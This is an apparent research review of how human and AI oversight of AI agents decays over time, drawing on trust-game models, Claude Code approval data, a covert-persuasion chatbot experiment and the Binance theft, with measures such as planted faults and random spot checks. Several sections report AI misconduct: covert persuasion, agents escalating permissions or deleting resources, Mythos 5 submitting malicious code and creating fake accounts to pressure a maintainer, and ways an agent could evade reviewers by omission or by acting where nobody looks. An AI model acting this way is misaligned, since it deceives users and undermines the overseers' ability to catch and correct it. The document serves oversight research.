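NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial in which 44 physicians diagnosed six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. About 70% did. The physicians had 20 hours of AI training and had already learned about AI's weaknesses. For one group, the researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions, in three of the six cases according to the newsletter AI-Rx. That group scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the group whose suggestions contained no errors, so training didn't make the physicians immune to flawed advice. The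 trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice, because both groups had access to ChatGPT.

The AI systems in these experiments were wrong much more often than a tool that people would rely on every day. The coding agent failed in four tasks out of six, and the dermatology system gave a wrong answer to roughly one question in eight. If the low-prevalence effect applies here, people would miss a larger share of a more reliable system's errors, though there would be fewer errors to miss. The experiments covered only a few tasks or cases, so they can't show how checking changes over weeks of good results. The best available evidence on that is usage data from deployed agents.

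### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

One experiment followed people for months while an AI system tried to exploit their trust. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot similar to popular commercial ones and paid people to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

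| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a monthly payment of $1,500 | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention, even though the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. When it did raise the subject, it used a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

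A lack of openings doesn't fully explain the results. Users whose earlier conversations suggested many openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with few, but their views changed no more. The weekly surveys also showed no build-up in the effect over time. The effect was about three times as large among people who had an opening in the previous 24 hours. That comparison isn't randomised, but it is consistent with each conversation having a small effect that soon wears off.

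In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a defector gains T − R in every round that its partner fails to notice, so it can gain a lot from a long relationship with a trusting partner. The gains from covert persuasion evidently don't accumulate in this way. The chatbot also had to keep each attempt small to avoid suspicion, and some users noticed anyway. On average, users rated it as slightly more biased than the ordinary chatbot and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it, although they trusted it just as much and used it about as often. This is good evidence that an agent gains little from a long relationship if it can only slip an occasional argument into other conversations.

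But other kinds of exploitation may be more profitable, because stolen money or leaked data may be impossible to recover, whereas a changed opinion can change back. The chatbot also didn't behave like a TUD player. To test that strategy, researchers would have to compare one strong attempt by a familiar chatbot, after weeks of good service, with the same attempt by an unfamiliar one. In this experiment, a separate chatbot inside the final survey held the open conversation, so we can't use its effect to measure what familiarity adds.

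There are some weak hints. Velez and colleagues also tested the two underlying models on people recruited elsewhere who had never used the platform. A single conversation moved their views by 0.56 or 0.82 standard deviations, depending on the model. The models can evidently be very persuasive to people new to the platform, but the samples differ too much for a direct comparison with its users. Among users of the covert chatbot, the effect was 0.060 for those who had trusted the platform beforehand and 0.021 for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

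The experiment also measured users' opinions but not whether they checked the chatbot's claims. We don't know whether they became less likely to check over the 12 weeks, or whether they would have let it book a trip or move money without checking.

### Individual habits and drifting populations

The trust games and the flight simulator support the claim that individuals check less after good or steady experience when checking uses up their resources. They don't test whether a population can lose its vigilance by neutral drift, because participants couldn't copy one another and most of the decline in checking occurred where it used up tokens or attention.

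Nobody stopped checking in the version of Goeschl and Jarke's game with free checks, which comes closest to the conditions for drift. This is some evidence that people don't simply lose the habit when checking is free and their partners are mostly honest. But the game lasted only 12 rounds, and players couldn't copy anyone who stopped.

A proper test would need groups in which newcomers replace experienced players one at a time and learn from those who remain. All partners would cooperate, checking would be free, and the experimenters would occasionally stage a defection in separate test rounds to see who still responded. Drift should leave some groups vigilant, whereas a hidden drawback of checking, such as boredom, should reduce vigilance in nearly all of them.

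An experiment to observe this drift would take a long time. Most unconditional cooperators that enter a group disappear before they can take over, and even in a group of ten, those that do take over by drift need 80 to 90 replacements on average. The experiment would be easy to run with software agents but expensive with people. An exploitative agent doesn't have to wait for a whole group to drift, because it can profit as soon as the person it works for stops checking.

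### Whether checking less is rational

One could reply that people *should* check a reliable system less. A check is worth making if the chance of an error, multiplied by the chance of catching it and by the loss it would cause, outweighs the effort of checking. Suppose that five more minutes of review would catch half of the silent defects in a program. If a missed defect takes an hour to repair, the extra review is worthwhile when more than one program in six has such a defect. If the repair takes an eight-hour working day, the review is worthwhile when more than one in 48 does. Reviewing everything regardless of these numbers wastes time.

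Much of the evidence fits this reply. First players in Goeschl and Jarke's paid version spent about 20 tokens each on checks, although checking every trusting move would have cost about 42, and the pairs earned as much in total as those with free information. The physicians in the dermatology experiment corrected almost five wrong answers for every right one they made wrong. AI reviewers can adjust too. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked financial summaries drafted by another AI and looked up more figures when the researchers told it that errors were more common, though not in the pattern that the paper's theory predicted.

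Unlike that reviewer, who knew the true error rate, a user has to estimate it from experience. To be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of an agent's outputs contain a defect, a user needs about 150 consecutive thorough reviews that find no defects. If each review catches only half of the defects, the user needs about 300. Outputs that the user accepted without checking don't count, because a hidden defect looks like a success. The programmers who were highly confident in faulty code probably had far too little evidence to justify their confidence.

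A more serious problem is that the calculation treats the error rate as fixed. That is reasonable for a flight computer, which fails no more often when the pilot looks away, but not for a partner that responds to being watched. In the paid version of the trust game, the second players correctly expected the first players to check less over time, and some waited for this before cheating. A first player who reasoned only from the partner's record would have seen less and less reason to check, just as checking was becoming more useful.

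*The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2025) shows that foreseeing this isn't enough to make a fully rational person keep checking. In the paper's model, a principal, such as a government that gives foreign aid, decides at each moment whether to keep supporting an agent. The agent can work to maintain quality, but the principal can observe quality only by paying for an inspection. Both sides understand each other's incentives perfectly.

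After an inspection finds good quality, the principal stops inspecting for a while because she already knows what she would find. The agent knows this and makes no effort. The principal anticipates this but still bears the loss. Her trust, meaning the probability she assigns to good quality, then declines. If shocks to quality arrive once a year on average, it falls from 100% to 78% after three months and 61% after six. The agent has no reason to make some effort until her trust is low enough for an inspection to be worth the cost and she starts to inspect at random.

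In this model, making inspections cheaper doesn't always improve the agent's behaviour. The principal may then inspect so often that the relationship is worth less to the agent, who has less reason to work to preserve it. This result depends on the agent caring about keeping the relationship.

The principal's difficulty is that she decides at each moment whether an inspection is worth its cost. She would do better if she could commit in advance. If the relationship is worth having at all, her best long-run policy would be to keep inspecting at a fixed rate, and the agent would then always make an effort. But she would already know that the agent was making an effort, so each inspection would tell her nothing new and she would always be tempted to skip the next one.

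## Records of how people supervise deployed AI agents

Companies that run AI agents can count how often users approve an action or interrupt the agent over months of real work, but it's much harder to tell whether users looked carefully.

### Approval and interruption in Claude Code

The most detailed record is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers millions of interactions with its models. At the time, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users by default to approve each action, such as running a command. Users could also let every action run automatically, and they could interrupt the agent. Anthropic can link the requests within Claude Code sessions, so it could compare users by how many sessions they had completed.

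Among people who signed up after 19 September 2025, users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and this share rose gradually to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users in this group also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

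Anthropic also studied individual actions by agents that its customers had built. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Claude classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as involving a person when none was involved, so the true figures are probably lower. Approving every step is more work when a task has many steps, so the difference fits the models in which checking takes effort.

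### Fading vigilance or a different way of supervising

Experienced users may be growing complacent, as people did in the flight simulator. A programmer who has approved hundreds of harmless actions might turn off the prompts and stop paying attention. Anthropic leans towards the view that experienced users instead stop approving each step but watch the agent and intervene when something goes wrong, which would explain why they interrupt more.

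However, the higher interruption rate is weaker evidence of continued vigilance than it seems. Users who approve each action by hand can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so they have less need to interrupt than users who approve automatically. Suppose users interrupt 1% of turns when they approve by hand and 21% when they approve automatically. Raising the share of turns with automatic approval from 20% to 40% then raises the average interruption rate from 5% to 9%, even if nobody becomes more attentive. The interruption rate also leaves out refusals at the prompt, so users may be stopping the agent less often overall.

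Many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 of them, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive. In another 14%, users had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. These figures also don't distinguish users who watch a whole turn and find nothing wrong from users who have stepped away, because neither group interrupts.

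Other data could separate the two explanations.

| Evidence | If vigilance is fading | If users supervise differently |
|---|---|---|
| Serious planted errors | Users catch fewer as they gain experience | Users catch about as many |
| Time from a mistake to an interruption | Grows | Stays short |
| Automatic approval | Spreads to risky work | Stays mostly on work that is easy to undo |
| Changed files and test results that users open | Fewer | About as many, but later in the task |

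Planted errors would be the most decisive test, because they measure what users catch regardless of how they supervise. The only evidence for the third row is an anecdote. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer named Kai who runs three or four sessions at once without approving each action, but returns to manual review when the work affects other teams. This fits a change in how people supervise, but Anthropic chose the example for an article promoting automatic approval.

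### Differences between new and experienced users

The experienced users may also have been different from the start. Suppose that a fifth of newcomers always approve automatically and the rest never do. If the first group is 2.7 times as likely to reach 750 sessions, it will make up 40% of the people who get that far, even though nobody has changed their habits. Such a difference is quite plausible, because reaching 750 sessions between late September and the study's publication in mid-February required about five sessions a day, weekends included, and few people would want to do that while approving every action by hand. Researchers would have to follow the same users from their first session to rule this out.

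Newcomers started with manual approval by default, so part of the rise may come from people learning that they could change the setting. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. If so, more would go wrong, and they would interrupt more often without being more alert.

Better models are another possible cause, since a user's 700th session came later than the 7th and often used a newer model. Among Anthropic staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Intervening less may have been a reasonable response to better results. But the longest turns among all users grew steadily from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October and January, without jumps when new models came out. This suggests that better models weren't the only cause.

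The study covers one company's models, and the Claude Code data come overwhelmingly from software engineering, where programmers can run code to see whether it works. In fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it, people may move away from step-by-step approval more slowly or in a different way.

### Later figures on approval

By August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* gives an earlier figure of 93%. Anthropic suspects that many users click through the prompts by reflex, but the approval rate alone can't establish this, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of the prompts if 97% of the actions were harmless. Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they do object to some things, though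 people can reject a plan because they prefer a different design.

Users' settings are clearer evidence of reduced checking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Almost half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without approval, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to allow practically anything. The share with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Such a rule is close to unconditional cooperation (ALLC), because it stays in force whatever the agent has done recently.

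Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and the testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, a feature that uses a classifier to review the agent's actions and block risky ones. Readers can calculate how the testers' decisions overlapped with auto mode's from the published totals.

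| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is good evidence that people who approve prompts one by one catch few dangerous commands, and catch fewer as a session goes on. It doesn't show what happens over months. The testers also had less to lose than ordinary users working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful.

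Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for different work.

Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans from 14 August. Approval figures from before and after that date are hard to compare because new users who keep the default settings no longer approve each action.

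Data from other companies are scarce. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, reports that its classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and that the software interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of chats in its automatic review mode. The 7% isn't comparable with the 9% of turns that experienced Claude Code users interrupt, because in that case the user interrupts the software. It also doesn't show whether supervision changes with experience.

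Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. He worries more about prompt injection than about damage an agent does by accident, because it lets an outsider control an agent the user trusts, by hiding malicious instructions in material the agent reads.

### The Binance theft

An outsider can also gain control of a trusted tool by breaking into the computers of people who use it. This happened at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which lost about $6.3 billion in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarised the company's investigation:

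1. In June, an engineer on the team that develops Binance's wallets downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance detected the infection and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's role and colleagues.
2. In September, someone posing as a project director approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several rounds of interviews, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware.
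3. On 20 October, the attackers used this engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems.
4. On 29 October, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers from the wallets.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, discussed the theft in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* in November 2026. Segal argued that only the attackers' use of the victim's AI was new. The other steps used familiar methods, including a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, and "none of it required a model". The AI tool was therefore involved in one of many steps, and the attackers might have reached the developers' systems another way.

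In *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, Landymore (2026) emphasizes the first infection more, which occurred when an employee tried to install an AI coding tool. But a tampered download of any software can infect a computer, and Binance caught that infection months before the theft.

The AI tool at Binance didn't behave like a trust-based defector (TUD), which cooperates until it is trusted and then defects. The fake recruiters came closer because they won the engineer's trust over several interviews before sending the malware. An outsider who takes over a trusted tool can skip winning trust because the company has already given the tool access. The tool's good record then doesn't predict what it will do next, so even a long trial wouldn't protect the user.

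The theft shows that outsiders can exploit the access a company gives its AI tools. It isn't evidence that vigilance had faded at Binance. Showing that would require records of how closely engineers had checked the tool in earlier months.

### Agents that cause harm without an outsider

Agents can also take harmful actions when no outsider is involved. Anthropic describes three such actions that auto mode blocked inside the company. In one case, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, it tried to stop processes and delete resources on a scale that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. In the third, it was setting up read-only access to billing data but chose a role with full administrative control. These look like careless ways to finish a task rather than attempts to profit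 from a user's trust. Yue's email agent, which deleted messages after losing an instruction, is a similar case.

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. According to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. This behavior is harder to explain as carelessness, though it caused no real-world harm.

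In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

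Here an agent tried to get past a human reviewer by deception, which is closer to exploitation than a careless deletion. But the reviewer was a stranger with no history of trusting the agent, and the agent didn't wait for anyone to become less vigilant. In none of these cases did a deployed agent serve its user well until the user stopped checking, and then exploit that user.

The models assume that such a defector can tell when it is trusted. Recent AI models do often suspect that they are being tested, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) addresses the problem this poses for oversight. Recognising a test is easier than knowing when a particular user has stopped checking, but an agent that can see whether its user has turned on automatic approval would have a strong clue.

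### Exploitation that nobody detects

The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that no agent has exploited a trusting user, because successful exploitation may look like good work. Anthropic's success rate for its own staff's sessions may be too high for this reason, since Claude judged whether each session succeeded and may have missed well-hidden faults.

The number of known incidents can fall while exploitation increases. Suppose an agent exploits its user in 1 task out of 1,000, and users always notice the exploitation when they review the task. If they review half of all tasks, they discover 50 cases in every 100,000 tasks. If they later review only a tenth of tasks while exploitation triples, they discover 30.

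People who do notice something may also have reasons to keep quiet. Segal points out that an employee who picked up malware during a job interview can't report it without admitting to looking for another job. Segal had no information that this happened at Binance, but expects companies to hear about such incidents late and incompletely unless they promise in advance not to punish the employee.

When two separate checks cover the same actions, researchers can estimate how many problems both missed. Ecologists use this method to count animals, by marking a first catch and then seeing what share of a second catch is already marked. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught 143 dangerous commands and auto mode caught 937, including 137 that the testers also caught. The estimated total is 143 × 937/137, or about 978, which implies that both checks missed about 35. The experiment actually included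 1,053 dangerous commands, and both checks missed 110 of them.

The estimate is too low because the two checks tended to miss the same commands. Testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but 5% of those it allowed. An agent trying to avoid detection would probably look for actions that both a person and a classifier would approve, which would make the estimate even less accurate.

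## Measures that keep people and agents checking

People and agents stop checking for different reasons, so no single measure will keep all of them checking. They may stop because checking makes no difference to anyone's payoff, because it takes too much effort, or because their attention flags. A learning agent may also overwrite a response it no longer uses. The table shows which cause each measure addresses and how good the evidence for the measure is.

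| Measure | Cause it addresses | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults | Rarity of real errors, and drift while nobody defects | Good in laboratory searches, mixed elsewhere |
| Random spot checks | Checks that no longer seem worth the effort | Strong in models, weak in practice |
| Cheaper checks | The effort of checking | Fairly good |
| Exposure to failures | Overconfidence and flagging attention | Good for brief effects, weak for lasting ones |
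| Auditors | Effort that every user would otherwise have to repeat | Weak, and mostly from airports |
| Sanctions | The partner's gain from exploiting users who don't check | Mostly models |
| Training against exploiters | Loss of unused responses in learning agents | Mostly theoretical |

### Planted faults

Many airports test their screeners with threat image projection (TIP), software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. When screeners report the threat, the software tells them it was fictional. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that under EU rules, screeners at many airports who catch too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. At the European airport studied in the paper, screeners caught 88% of the images.

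Planted faults are a deliberate version of the occasional defectors that keep conditional cooperation ahead in models. Tkadlec and colleagues found the same benefit from moderate mutation when new strategies were mostly defectors (ALLD) as when all strategies were equally likely, so planting only bad behaviour should be enough.

In those models, players who never retaliate lose payoff to each defector. Reviewers likewise have to lose something when they miss a planted fault. Suppose that a thorough review takes five minutes and one output in 50 contains a planted fault. A reviewer who cares only about their own time saves 250 minutes by skipping 50 reviews, so the penalty for a miss has to take up more of their time than that. If the penalty is only an hour of retraining, the organisation has to plant a fault in more than one output in 12.

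Planted faults can also help people who are trying their best, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. The best test is Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues' *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026). Participants searched for rare letters among similar shapes. In one block, the researchers added 50 images that always contained a target, and told participants after each one whether they had found it. In the eye-tracking version, the share of real targets that the 32 participants found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. Much of the gain came from targets that people would otherwise never have looked at. A further experiment suggested that planted targets help by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone doesn't explain the benefit.

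The benefit didn't extend to kinds of target the researchers never planted. When participants searched for two letters and every planted target was the same letter, they became no better at finding the other. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an earlier experiment in which people searched for water bottles and guns. The bottles appeared in 44% of images, but this didn't help people find the guns, which appeared in 1%. Planted arithmetic errors therefore probably won't help a reviewer notice that an AI agent has given itself extra permissions. An exploitative agent would gain most from a kind of fault that nobody plants, so organisations would have to keep adding new kinds, including some that nobody has yet seen in practice.

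Chen and Howe got less encouraging results when they compared two ways of reading simulated breast scans that take about the same amount of work. Either two people read every scan, or one person reads each scan and uses the time saved to read extra scans with planted tumours. The planted tumours raised the share of scans with a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of two experiments, people found more real targets but also raised more false alarms, with no convincing evidence that they had become better at telling scans with targets from scans without them. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial, but each experiment had only 14 first readers, too few to rule out a moderate improvement.

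Catching more faults may justify more false alarms. The reviewer in the earlier calculation on rare errors uses a cut-off that depends on how common faults are. Among 1,000 real outputs with ten faults, this reviewer catches about one fault and raises less than one false alarm on average. Adding 100 planted faults brings the share of faulty items to 10%. The reviewer then catches four or five of the ten real faults and raises about 18 false alarms. That is worthwhile if missing a fault does at least five times as much harm as a false alarm, not counting the time spent on the planted items.

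Planted faults also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 TIP images. The ratings imply that 34% of such images contain a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners who learn to recognise these images can score well without getting better at finding real weapons. Planted errors in text or code should be easier to disguise because they needn't leave a visual trace.

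*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes planting mistakes in the advice that AI systems give people at work. Investigators would choose a mistake serious enough to matter but not too obvious, assess the risk and run the drill unannounced. They would then correct any harm and debrief the user. A hospital could keep drills away from emergencies or let doctors suspend them. Hunter and colleagues would allow drills for nuclear command only in a separate training environment. They also warn that users might become too suspicious of good advice, or switch to an AI system that their employer doesn't monitor.

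*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests a break, a change of task or retraining after a missed fault. The paper acknowledges that this is workplace surveillance, that employers could use the scores to judge performance, and that people may start working to raise their scores. Individual scores are also unreliable over short periods. With ten planted faults a month, someone who catches 88% on average would score 70% or less about one month in nine. An employer who wants a miss to have consequences would therefore do better to judge people on a year of results than on a month.

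Neither proposal includes an experiment, and the closest large workplace trial had disappointing results. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent ten rounds of fake scam emails to more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organisation over eight months. They concluded that training people after they fell for a fake email had limited value. Expert Insights' *Phishing Training Falls Short* puts the reduction in phishing failures at 1.7%. This may be because about one fake email a month hardly changes how common scams seem, whereas planted images made up at least a sixth of what Becker and colleagues' participants saw. If so, planted faults need to be frequent to improve detection, although a few would be enough to show that a team has stopped checking.

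### Random spot checks

Spot checks are for users who have decided, often reasonably, that full review takes too much time. Han and colleagues' trust-based cooperator (TUC) continues to check at random after its trial period, and the randomness matters as much as the rate. An agent that knows a user checks every twentieth output can exploit the other 19 indefinitely. If the user checks a random 5% instead, the agent has a 38% chance of exploiting 19 outputs in a row without detection, and a 5% chance of exploiting 60 in a row.

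Keeping the checking rate above zero is hard. When deceivers are rare enough, a user earns the most by never checking, and a long run of good results makes each further check look pointless. One remedy, suggested by Achim and Knoepfle's model, is to commit to a fixed rate in advance. A program could choose which outputs the user has to review, so that the user doesn't decide each time whether a check is worthwhile. It should choose after the agent has finished, so that the agent can't see which outputs someone will check.

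Random checks are good at revealing frequent problems but bad at stopping rare ones. Suppose a user checks 5% of 1,000 outputs and always recognises a fault. If one output in 20 is faulty, the user has a 92% chance of finding at least one. If one in 100 is faulty, the chance falls to 39%. A single large theft would get through 95% of the time. Irreversible actions therefore need a check every time, before they happen.

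But asking people to check too many actions can make them less careful. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) points out that someone on their three-hundredth approval request is likely to approve a malicious action by reflex, while someone who gets only five may read each one carefully. The paper concludes that the safest policy is to request approval less often than possible.

In Anthropic's experiment, testers rejected fewer planted commands as a session went on. Suppose an agent takes hundreds of actions and a dangerous one comes late. By the experiment's figures, a user who has to approve every action has about a 5% chance of stopping it. If the user is asked about only a few actions chosen by a filter, and the dangerous one is among them, the chance is 17%. Asking less often is therefore safer only if the filter selects more than about 30% of dangerous actions. Asking about a random 5%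 of actions would stop fewer than one in 100 dangerous ones.

Random checks are still useful alongside a filter, which always leaves the same kinds of action unchecked. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent that can predict what people are unlikely to inspect can limit its misconduct to those actions. With random checks, no kind of action is completely safe for the agent.

The best practical evidence comes from US airports, where undercover testers regularly try to carry prohibited items through security. According to Good Morning America, screeners failed to stop the testers 95% of the time in a round of tests that became public in 2015. The result led to a new training academy, and screeners did better in the next round two years later, though still poorly. Meanwhile, screeners in Europe were catching most planted X-ray images. The figures come from different countries and measure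 different things, but they suggest that people can do well on a familiar test while the checkpoint as a whole fails. This is a good reason to vary the form of spot checks as well as their timing. The improvement after 2015 is only weak evidence that the tests made screeners more vigilant, because the agency changed its training and procedures at the same time.

### Cheaper checks

If people stop checking because it takes too much effort, reducing the effort should help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed annotations suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct the system's mistakes when correcting took extra work. This is good evidence that effort matters, although the extra work was in fixing errors that people may already have noticed.

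Making an agent more transparent helps only if people can quickly check what it shows them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations made people rely too much on AI, but reduced this overreliance when checking the answer was easier than doing the task alone. A link to the exact sentence that supports a claim therefore probably helps more than ten pages of an agent's reasoning. Mitchell and colleagues add that explanations can be wrong, and that better tools don't help a reviewer who is exhausted or doesn't understand the work. They suggest automating checks that need no judgement and letting people review related changes together.

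A quicker check is better only if it still catches enough defects. In the earlier example, a five-minute review that catches half of the silent defects was worthwhile if more than one program in six had a defect. If a tool cuts the review to one minute and it still catches half, the threshold falls to one in 30. But if the one-minute review catches only a tenth of the defects, the threshold is one in six again, so the tool hasn't made checking more worthwhile and may give the user a false sense of security.

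AI reviewers are the most ambitious attempt to reduce the work of checking. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, so using several reviewers evidently helps a lot. But the seven errors they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. An agent that wanted to deceive such reviewers would therefore do better to leave something out than to state something false. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so we can't tell how much human work the systems would save.

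Verification tools also give users something new to trust, because a user who no longer reads the code relies on the tests. *Trusting the Tool* examines whether AI systems share this weakness when they use a scanning program to look for security flaws. One of the remedies it tests, taken from research on people, is to make the AI system commit to its own answer before it sees the tool's.

The software engineer in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) checked the tests that AI agents wrote. Whenever an agent wrote a test for a failure, the engineer could recreate that failure on purpose and see whether the test caught it. Planted faults work much better on automated tests than on people, because a program doesn't get tired, resent the surveillance or learn to recognise the exercise. The project's checks covered 69 of 84 relevant security concerns that outside experts had identified.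 This is a good result for checks that grew mostly out of earlier failures, but 15 concerns still had no check.

### Exposure to failures

People who have seen a system fail tend to watch it more closely. In a flight simulator study by Parasuraman and colleagues, people noticed more failures when the automation's reliability varied than when it was constant. It is unclear how long this effect lasts.

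The coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues suggests that the benefit of seeing a visible failure fades quickly. It seemed to disappear after one correct task, and overall, participants resolved 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure and 40% of those that came after it. A regular AI user the researchers interviewed recalled that a made-up citation had "snapped me out of it", which fits a strong but brief effect.

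Chen and Howe describe a similar pattern in research on baggage screening. In one experiment, people examined 1,000 images, 2% of which contained a target. When the researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 images, with targets in half the images, participants missed rare targets no more often than they would have missed common ones. However, the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images, and the bursts added 40% to the work.

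Seeing one's own mistakes may have a longer effect. Participants in the coding experiment resolved more silent defects after they had seen how their first solutions performed, although practice may have helped too. If the feedback caused the improvement, it did so while barely changing their average confidence, which went from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5. Repeating the experiment with a group that practises but doesn't see its results could help separate the effect of feedback from that of practice.

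An employer can vary how much a tool helps rather than how reliable it is, since nobody wants a tool that fails more often. Mitchell and colleagues propose that people should regularly switch between doing a task with AI and doing it alone, which would also preserve the skills they need to recognise a fault. A user who loses those skills but keeps checking may be no safer than one who has stopped checking. Skill seemed to matter in the coding experiment, where beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

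Systems can also require people to record their own answer before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance. It also loses much of the time saved by using AI, and Mitchell and colleagues note that users may dislike such systems. It is probably best for occasional, high-stakes decisions.

### Auditors and the problem of who checks them

When thousands of people use the same AI system, it is wasteful for all of them to run the same checks. A specialist with better access and more expertise can check once for everyone. Governments are starting to require this. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster explains that Illinois will be the first US state to require large developers of frontier AI (the most capable models) to undergo annual independent audits, beginning in 2028.

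A legal requirement solves one of the problems in Achim and Knoepfle's model, where a principal who has just seen good results is always tempted to skip the next inspection. The law requires an audit every year, however good the last one was. But yearly audits leave long gaps. Suppose a developer stops making an effort after it passes, and events that can spoil quality arrive once a year on average, as in the earlier example from that model. The chance that quality is still good just before the next audit is then only 37%. A developer that knows the date can also prepare for it, as a trust-based defector (TUD) would. Annual audits would deter such a developer better if the auditors could also make unannounced visits or examine records from the whole year.

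What an audit measures matters as much as how often it happens. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes two ways to audit the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether overseers have had adequate training and whether there is a stop button, or could watch overseers at work to see whether they catch errors. A checklist is much cheaper, but it could easily lead the auditor to the wrong conclusion. The physicians in the trial described by NEJM Clinician would presumably have passed the item on training, yet flawed suggestions still misled them.

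Auditors can lose vigilance for the same reasons users do. They rarely see a serious violation, each thorough audit takes a lot of work, and a careless audit looks the same as a careful one until something goes wrong. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, an auditor who finds problems may also lose a client. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that an AI system's work be approved by people who don't benefit from its approval, and the same principle applies to auditors.

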